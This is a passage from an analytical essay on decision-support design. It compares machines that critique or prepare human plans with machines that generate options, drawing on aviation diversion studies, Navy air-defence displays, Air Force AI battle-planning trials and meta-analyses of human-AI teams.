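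As automation increased, data controllers looked more at the tool and less at the radar, so their radar controllers got less help. In heavy traffic, the radar controllers needed that help and drew their partners away from planning. Controllers also trusted the tool least in heavy traffic, although the software was the same. Willems and Heiney concluded that the tool would probably go unused then unless the two jobs changed.

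Controllers with full automation spent much longer talking to the neighbouring sector in light traffic than in heavy traffic. Willems and Heiney suggested that the controllers had time to work out detailed plans and discuss them. This fits the idea that contingency planning belongs in quiet periods, and suggests that someone has to be free to do it. In a two-pilot cockpit, one pilot could work on the plan while the other watches the instruments, but then only one pilot would be watching them.

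### NASA's diversion tools

NASA has studied whether one pilot could fly an airliner with support from automation and someone on the ground. Diverting to another airport is a hard test of this because it creates a lot of work, and a second pilot normally shares the work and catches mistakes. In a series of simulator experiments, researchers developed a tool that rated nearby airports and recommended where to divert.

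A later version let the operator on the ground change how much weight the tool gave to factors such as arrival time and the services at each airport, and see how the recommendations changed. This is a what-if aid for the machine's priorities, not for the operator's own plan. The researchers also added 13 "plays", or prepared responses to problems in flight. When an operator chose a play, a checklist appeared that divided the tasks between the operator and the computer. The designers had written the plays, so the operators did not prepare these responses themselves.

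Four flight dispatchers and two pilots used the ground station with and without these features. They followed about 30 aircraft at a time and handled six diversions in a 50-minute session. They preferred the version with the features, and both their own ratings and eye-tracking data indicated a lower workload. When the researchers put a version of the tool in a simulated cockpit, 12 airline pilots said it made diversion decisions easier and reduced their workload.

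These results provide little evidence about contingency planning. They are mostly opinions from a few people, and several features changed at once. Since the tool recommended airports, its success would support option generation at least as much as planning ahead.

An earlier experiment in the series bears more directly on the value of preparation. Thirty-five airline pilots took turns working from the ground to support an aircraft in trouble. Some had been following the flight before the problem arose, while others received it with only a brief message. The two groups performed no differently, and the researchers concluded that people with good displays could catch up quickly. This is a reason to doubt that early involvement always helps, although the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest benefit, and following a flight is not the same as preparing for its problems.

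### Preparing for a diversion before the emergency

One pilot in Zhang and colleagues' study said that working through FOR-DEC, a step-by-step decision-making method that many airlines teach, can take hours when the fuel may last only 30 minutes. Contingency planning is meant to solve this problem.

Zhang and colleagues compared an aid that recommends airports with one that helps pilots prepare. They divided 32 professional pilots from four German airlines, with a median of 2,500 flying hours, into four groups of eight. The pilots flew an Airbus A320 simulator one at a time. Every pilot had a tablet with a map and a table of nearby airports, showing the runways, weather, flight time and fuel that would remain on arrival.

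- The baseline group had only the map and the table, and could open them only once an emergency had begun.
- The recommendation group also got up to three suggested airports once an emergency had begun.
- The continuous-support group could use the table throughout the flight. Yellow and red highlights marked possible problems at each airport, such as a wet runway. In an emergency the highlights changed to suit it, so a crosswind that was normally harmless might turn red after an engine failure. This version never recommended an airport.
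- The combined group had continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

Continuous support covers part of what a contingency planner does. It helps pilots watch for changes at their alternates and think about a backup plan. But it doesn't prompt them to list assumptions, calculate the last moment for each response or write a response down.

Every pilot faced the same three problems: an engine failure after leaving Geneva, a passenger's heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and the sudden closure of the destination airport, Hamburg, about an hour before landing.

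Preparation helped most with the heart attack. Five of the eight pilots with continuous support, and three of the eight with the combined version, used a plan they had already made. Many in the combined group had already chosen Casablanca for emergencies, and they took the computer's matching recommendation as confirmation. They decided 82 seconds faster on average than pilots who had only the recommendations and had to check Casablanca from scratch. The difference was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

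After the engine failure, pilots in all three groups with AI support decided faster than the baseline group, by 85 seconds with recommendations, 99 with continuous support and 119 with both. Zhang and colleagues did not count the time pilots had spent preparing in normal flight. That is reasonable, since continuous support is meant to move work to a time when pilots are less rushed, but the faster decisions do not show that it reduced the total work.

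Only two of the 16 pilots who could prepare used a ready-made plan after the engine failure. The pilots had to deal with the engine first, which took several minutes, and by then the aircraft had moved. A planner could help by updating its time limits as the aircraft moves, so that pilots return to a current version of their plan.

The Hamburg closure was not urgent, and the pilots needed an airport close to Hamburg. Those who had prepared had mostly thought about where to land quickly, so again only two used a plan they had prepared. Decision times did not differ between the groups.

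This problem also contained a trap. The computer recommended Hanover, the usual alternate for Hamburg, without accounting for traffic. Other flights were diverting there too, and it was running out of room. The table shows how many pilots chose Hanover without considering the traffic.

| | Baseline | Recommendations | Continuous support | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose Hanover without considering traffic | 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

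Recommendations clearly seem to have done harm. If they had made no difference, a gap at least this large between the baseline and recommendation groups would occur about 2 per cent of the time. Two pilots in the recommendation group did think of the traffic, but both had ignored the recommendations and come up with their own options.

Zhang and colleagues also conclude that continuous support lets pilots think further beyond the limits of the system. The evidence for this is much weaker. They compared each group only with the baseline, and the pilots with no AI support did best. If the six pilots given recommendations are compared directly with the four given continuous support, a gap as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 30 per cent of the time.

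The highlights may explain why continuous support did not protect pilots better. Berlin was a sound choice, but its runway was slightly wet and the software marked this in red. Pilots in the baseline group saw the same information without the colour and dismissed it in a few words. Pilots with highlights also thought the runway was fine, but many found the red hard to ignore, and one said it made him look more at Hanover. A contingency planner that colours its warnings could steer people the same way, even if it never recommends an airport.

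A prompt about assumptions, such as "Does the alternate have room?", might have helped more by giving pilots a reason to think about the other flights leaving Hamburg's airspace. But the designers would have had to think of traffic first, and then they could just as well have added it to the recommendations. Prompts have an advantage only when designers can foresee a question but the software can't answer it.

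Nine pilots said that continuous support helped them get to know the system and improved their awareness. Zhang and colleagues did not measure awareness directly, with SAGAT or any other method. They could have paused the simulator just before each emergency, hidden the displays and asked every pilot which airports were within reach and what was wrong with each. If preparing for a diversion improves awareness, pilots with continuous support should have known more at that point.

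## When a machine that generates options is the better choice

Decision aids that critique plans or prepare contingencies depend on a person with the time and knowledge to plan. If people lack either, or would plan much worse than the machine, there is little reason to make the machine wait for their plan.

### Too little time to form a plan

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that generates options, and few people would want to replace it with one that critiques plans. When another aircraft comes dangerously close, the system tells the pilots to climb or descend. They have well under a minute, so a system that waited for their plan and then commented on it would be useless. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew obeyed its system's instruction to descend. The other crew followed a controller's instruction to descend, although their own system was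 telling them to climb.

Naval air defence crews have minutes rather than seconds to respond. *The Impact of a Response Management Tool* (St. John, 1998) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down seven minutes after take-off. Officers may have to judge many aircraft at once, and in earlier Navy simulations most of their errors were omissions, such as failing to take defensive measures.

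The Navy's response manager, described in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison), was a display meant to reduce these omissions. It listed responses that the Navy had planned in advance, such as sending a warning or readying a weapon. A bar for each response showed the distances at which it would be effective, a pointer showed how far away the aircraft was, and colours marked what the crew had already done. The display showed these responses to officers who may not have thought of any, though it didn't invent them. The paper reports that a set of six displays, including this one, significantly improved experienced officers' decisions, but that result doesn't show how much the response manager contributed.

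St. John tested whether the contents of the list changed what officers ordered. Sixteen U.S. Navy officers looked at printed snapshots of eight aircraft approaching their ship, five of them probably commercial and three probably hostile. They had 15 seconds to give an order for each, and they also rated its threat from 1 to 7. Every officer saw the same eight snapshots with three versions of the list:

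- The generic version showed every response, from monitoring the aircraft to engaging it.
- The aircraft-specific version showed only the five mildest responses for a probable airliner or civilian helicopter, and only the others for a probable enemy.
- The combined version showed every response and used colour to mark the ones that suited the aircraft.

With the short list for commercial aircraft, officers gave milder orders than with either full list. They could order something that wasn't on the list, and they remembered the snapshots from one round to the next. The version of the list had no detectable effect on their orders for probable enemies.

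The officers' threat ratings did not vary with the list, so the short list seems to have changed which responses they considered but not how dangerous they thought the aircraft was. This is some evidence that a machine's options can influence a decision without distorting the person's understanding of the situation. However, one rating is a crude measure of understanding, and 16 officers are too few to reveal a small shift.

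Officers who had commanded ships or directed their weapons were influenced as much as the less experienced ones. This fits poorly with the recognition-primed account of expertise, which implies that experts should have little use for a list. St. John often saw officers go through the visible responses in order, sometimes tracing them with a finger, deciding on each as they went.

The study had no condition without a list, and St. John did not judge which orders were right, so it can't show that a list helps. But it suggests that hiding options is riskier than marking some of them as recommended. Officers responded much the same with the combined version as with the unmarked list. Seven of the ten officers St. John asked preferred the combined version, and none preferred the short lists. Marking can do harm, though, since red highlights in the Airbus simulator seem to have discouraged pilots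 from choosing a suitable airport.

### More plans than anyone can search

Suppose the storm that closed the circling airliner's destination also forces 11 other flights to divert, and four airports are available. The 12 aircraft could be assigned to those airports in 4¹², or about 16.8 million, ways. A person checking one assignment a second would need 194 days to check them all.

If every crew picks its own best alternate, the nearest airport may fill up, as Hanover did in the simulator. A critiquing aid could warn a dispatcher that an assignment sends too many aircraft to one airport, but correcting one fault at a time may never lead to a good overall plan. A computer can check every assignment against fuel and parking space, so it makes sense to have the computer generate the options.

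The machine then has to show its results in a form people can use. Pfaff and colleagues (2013), in *Supporting Complex Decision Making Through Option Awareness*, studied displays that show how a whole set of options performs. They use "option awareness" to mean understanding how desirable each option is and why, including the points at which a small change would make another option better.

In the holding case, the software could run each plan against 100 possible paths of the storm. The crew might see something like this (the numbers are invented):

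| Plan | Storm paths in which they reach their destination | Storm paths in which they land below the reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Hold up to 25 minutes, then B | 45 | 0 |
| Hold up to 50 minutes, then A | 60 | 8 |

A single recommendation or a ranking would hide this trade-off. With the display, the crew decides whether 15 more chances of reaching the destination are worth eight chances of landing with too little fuel.

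In experiments by Pfaff and colleagues, people playing emergency managers made decisions such as how many fire trucks to send, weighing the cost of sending them against possible damage and casualties. Those who could see how the options performed chose the most robust one, the one least sensitive to uncertainty about the situation, more often than those who saw only information about the emergency. They also decided faster and with more confidence. In a related experiment by Liu and colleagues, pairs of people made better joint decisions when the display showed how their options worked together. The display helped most when combining each person's favourite option did not give the best result, as with the 12 diverting flights.

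These experiments show that option sets can work better than information about the situation alone, but they don't compare option sets with critiques. The extra confidence could be a drawback if the simulation is wrong, since an option is robust only against the uncertainties that designers put into the model.

### Plans of attack in under a minute

The U.S. Air Force has been comparing machine-generated courses of action with human ones in a series of tests called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software companies build planning tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons, and the Air Force tries out the tools in simulated combat.

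| Experiment | People with their usual methods | With the AI tools | Quality of the plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, summer 2025 | No figure | Seven times faster | No more mistakes than people made |
| DASH-2, 2025 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | "On par" with people, but not all viable |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute | Best tool 97% viable, people 48% |
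| MASH, May 2026 | One task in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six tasks in that time | No figure |

The Air Force made all these measurements itself, except for the last row, which is one participant's estimate. Its public accounts omit how many people took part, how many plans it judged and what made a plan viable.

According to ExecutiveGov, battle managers in DASH-1 worked through a scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with the prototypes. They may have been faster the second time partly because they had practised.

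*Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, an official Air Force article by Henley, reports that the machines in DASH-2 were about as accurate as people. But in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude says that some of the machines' plans wouldn't work. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Both accounts can be true if people's plans often had faults too. Henley adds that a single adjustment would have raised the validity of one tool's recommendations from 70 to more than 90 per cent. Two companies each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem, far more than anyone could check.

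Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, another official article, gives the 97 and 48 per cent from DASH-3. These figures probably make the machines look better than they are, because they compare the best tool with people's overall performance. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The company behind the best tool had tidied the briefing data and rewritten the narrative parts so that its software could use them. The human planners had to remember about 20 pages of unfamiliar material and handle problems outside their normal training in one hour, while the organisers deliberately put them under pressure. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

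According to Henley, the simulation also couldn't fully include the weather, so people introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. DASH-3 was therefore a poor test of whether developers had fixed the kind of error that Claude described.

Some of Ohlund's caveats also support the case for option generation, because such tools are meant for stressed people with an unfamiliar problem and little time. The experiment is good evidence that a well-prepared tool can outperform such people, but much weaker evidence about experienced staff doing familiar work.

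The results from 2026 add little so far. In May, a larger experiment called MASH combined tools for three successive steps of planning. Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* quotes the captain whose estimate appears in the table, but the captain was comparing his team with itself a week earlier. According to Ohlund in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, analysis was continuing and early trends matched the previous results. In a later DASH, crews did baseline runs and runs with the companies' tools, but Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no figures for speed or viability.

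A tool can also produce poor options because it has misunderstood the problem. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models on mission analysis, the step in which a military staff defines the problem before proposing solutions. Each model read ten to twelve documents about an invented crisis and wrote a brief. Another model graded the briefs against 1,257 pass-or-fail items that planning experts wrote for the ten crises.

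The best model got 62 per cent of the items right. The models met 58 per cent of the requirements that a single document stated outright, but only 33 per cent of those they had to infer. They were especially weak at looking ahead, meeting 31 per cent of the requirements about what the commander would need to know before deciding and 38 per cent of those about where and when decisions would arise. Omissions made up six in ten of the failures.

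Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues graded no briefs written by people, so a human staff might have done better or worse. But the omissions matter for option generation because if a machine misses a constraint when it defines the problem, all ten of its plans may violate that constraint, and comparing them won't reveal the mistake. People first organised the material for the best DASH-3 tool, which may be part of why it did so well.

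### Users who have no plan to offer

One participant in DASH-3 was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. This person might not have been able to write a sensible plan to jam an enemy radar for a decision aid to critique. Another participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the AI's plans as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation, according to Henley.

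A machine that produces 80 per cent of a solution is most useful to someone who can supply the rest. People who can't make a plan will often be poor at judging one, especially at finding subtle errors. Even so, someone whose own plans work half the time is better off accepting a machine's plans if those work 70 per cent of the time and their failures are no worse.

Relying on generated options may do harm later, because people who only accept plans get little practice at making them. Clinicians in Kenya appeared to learn from a critic over a few weeks. When novices are supposed to become experts, it seems sensible to train them with a critic and give them generated options only when a real case is beyond them.

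### When the machine is far more accurate

A hypothetical calculation shows when accepting a machine's recommendations leads to fewer errors than having the person plan first. Suppose a person working alone makes 200 errors in 1,000 decisions, and a machine errs in 10 per cent of cases, independently of the person. If people accept everything the machine recommends, they make 100 errors.

Now suppose the person plans first, and the same machine critiques any plan that differs from its own answer. Suppose also that people adopt the machine's answer after 80 per cent of correct critiques and 40 per cent of wrong ones.

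- The person is wrong and the machine is right in 180 cases. People heed 144 of these critiques and ignore 36, which leaves 36 errors.
- Both are wrong in 20 cases, and these stay wrong.
- The person is right and the machine is wrong in 80 cases. People heed 32 of these critiques and spoil a sound plan each time.

That makes 88 errors, slightly fewer than the 100 from accepting every recommendation. The next table varies the machine's error rate and the share of correct critiques that people heed. Throughout, people heed wrong critiques half as often as correct ones.

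| Machine's error rate | Accept every recommendation | Plan first, heed 50% | Plan first, heed 80% | Plan first, heed 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 errors | 106 | 50 | 21 |
| 5% | 50 errors | 115 | 64 | 39 |
| 10% | 100 errors | 130 | 88 | 67 |
| 20% | 200 errors | 160 | 136 | 124 |

When the machine is no better than the person, it is clearly better for the person to plan first and the machine to critique the plan. If the machine errs 2 per cent of the time, people would have to heed about 96 per cent of its correct critiques for planning first to do as well as having the machine generate options. That threshold falls to 88 per cent if the machine errs 5 per cent of the time, and to 71 per cent if it errs 10 per cent of the time. For comparison, the Kenyan clinicians at least partly followed 77 per cent of the advice that came with red alerts, while hospital doctors override around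 90 per cent of drug-interaction alerts.

Critiquing can win only because these people are better than chance at telling good critiques from bad. If they heeded both kinds equally often, the errors would be

(share ignored × person's error rate) + (share heeded × machine's error rate).

If a person can't tell when the machine is wrong, the error rate of the two together always lies between the person's and the machine's. So if the machine is more accurate, the person can only make the results worse.

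*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the people or the AI did better alone. When the AI alone beat the people, the combination tended to lose some of the AI's advantage. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI.

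The losses were in decision-making tasks, and combinations did relatively better at creating content. Planning involves both, so it is unclear which result applies. The experiments were also published before mid-2023 and weren't designed to compare option generation with critiquing.

Whether the person or the machine does better depends on the user's expertise as well as on the machine. Takita and colleagues (2025) pooled 83 studies of medical diagnosis in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Diagnostic Performance Comparison Between Generative AI and Physicians* and found no significant difference between AI and non-expert doctors, but experts did significantly better than the AI. Newer models would probably compare differently, but the results still suggest that the same tool could sensibly recommend diagnoses to a junior doctor and critique those of a specialist.

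### The failures behind the average

Every error in the table counts as equally harmful. But one machine that errs 2 per cent of the time might make small mistakes at random, while another might handle every routine case well and fail on all the unusual ones. Their error rates are the same, but the second machine may fail when a mistake is most dangerous.

In the row for 2 per cent, with people heeding 80 per cent of correct critiques, planning first leaves about 39 errors in which the person ignored a correct critique and 10 in which the machine was wrong. Accepting everything leaves 20 machine errors. Planning first is therefore the better choice if a machine error does more than about four times as much harm as a person's error. That is quite possible in aviation, where one bad diversion could do more harm than dozens of slightly wasteful ones.

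People can rescue an unusual situation, as the Qantas crew did when they set aside the computer's list of actions. A crew used to accepting recommendations might have been less ready to do this. There are signs that people do worse after a failure if they had left the decision to a machine.

But an engaged person may not be able to help. They have to notice that the machine is wrong, know something better to do, and have time to do it. If each of these has an even chance, they will correct one failure in eight. A person who plans first might then prevent two or three of the machine's 20 errors but let through dozens of their own. The Qantas crew had well over an hour and a great deal of experience, but a battle manager who needs 16 minutes to write three plans can't properly check ten that arrive in eight seconds without giving up most of the speed that made the tool attractive.

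I would put the circling airliner closer to Qantas than to the battle manager.

The crew has half an hour, knows how to plan a diversion, and can ask a controller about things the software has no data on.

### Mixed designs

A designer can have the person propose plans first and the machine add options afterwards. The pilots might enter "hold for 25 minutes, then B" and "go to A now", and the screen would then add only plans that differ substantially from theirs, such as a third airport they hadn't considered. They would still have to examine the situation themselves, and they would also see a wider range of options than an aid that only critiques plans would give them.

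The evidence on having people make a judgment before they see the machine's is mixed. Radiologists who judged first resisted the AI's good advice as well as its bad advice, and clinicians scored about the same whether they or a language model went first. Students also completed fewer tasks when they and the machine both generated options, though they were under time pressure. Neither the radiologist study nor the clinician study measured situation awareness, so the main reason for having people go first remains untested.

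Another design would change the aid's role according to the time remaining. The aid would critique the crew's plans while they still had time to plan, and recommend an airport only if they had entered nothing by, say, minute 25 of the hold. This would suit a job that is usually slow and occasionally urgent. Crews would need to practise the change, because people adapt less well when decision-making, rather than other work, switches between them and the machine.

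St. John suggested a simpler mixture, with prompts for thinking listed among the options. Because officers tended to work down whatever list they saw, an entry such as "consider alternative explanations for aircraft behavior" might get their attention at the right moment. He admitted that such entries could look clumsy, and he did not test them. A trial would be easy, needing only the same snapshots, one more version of the list, and some aircraft whose first identification was wrong.
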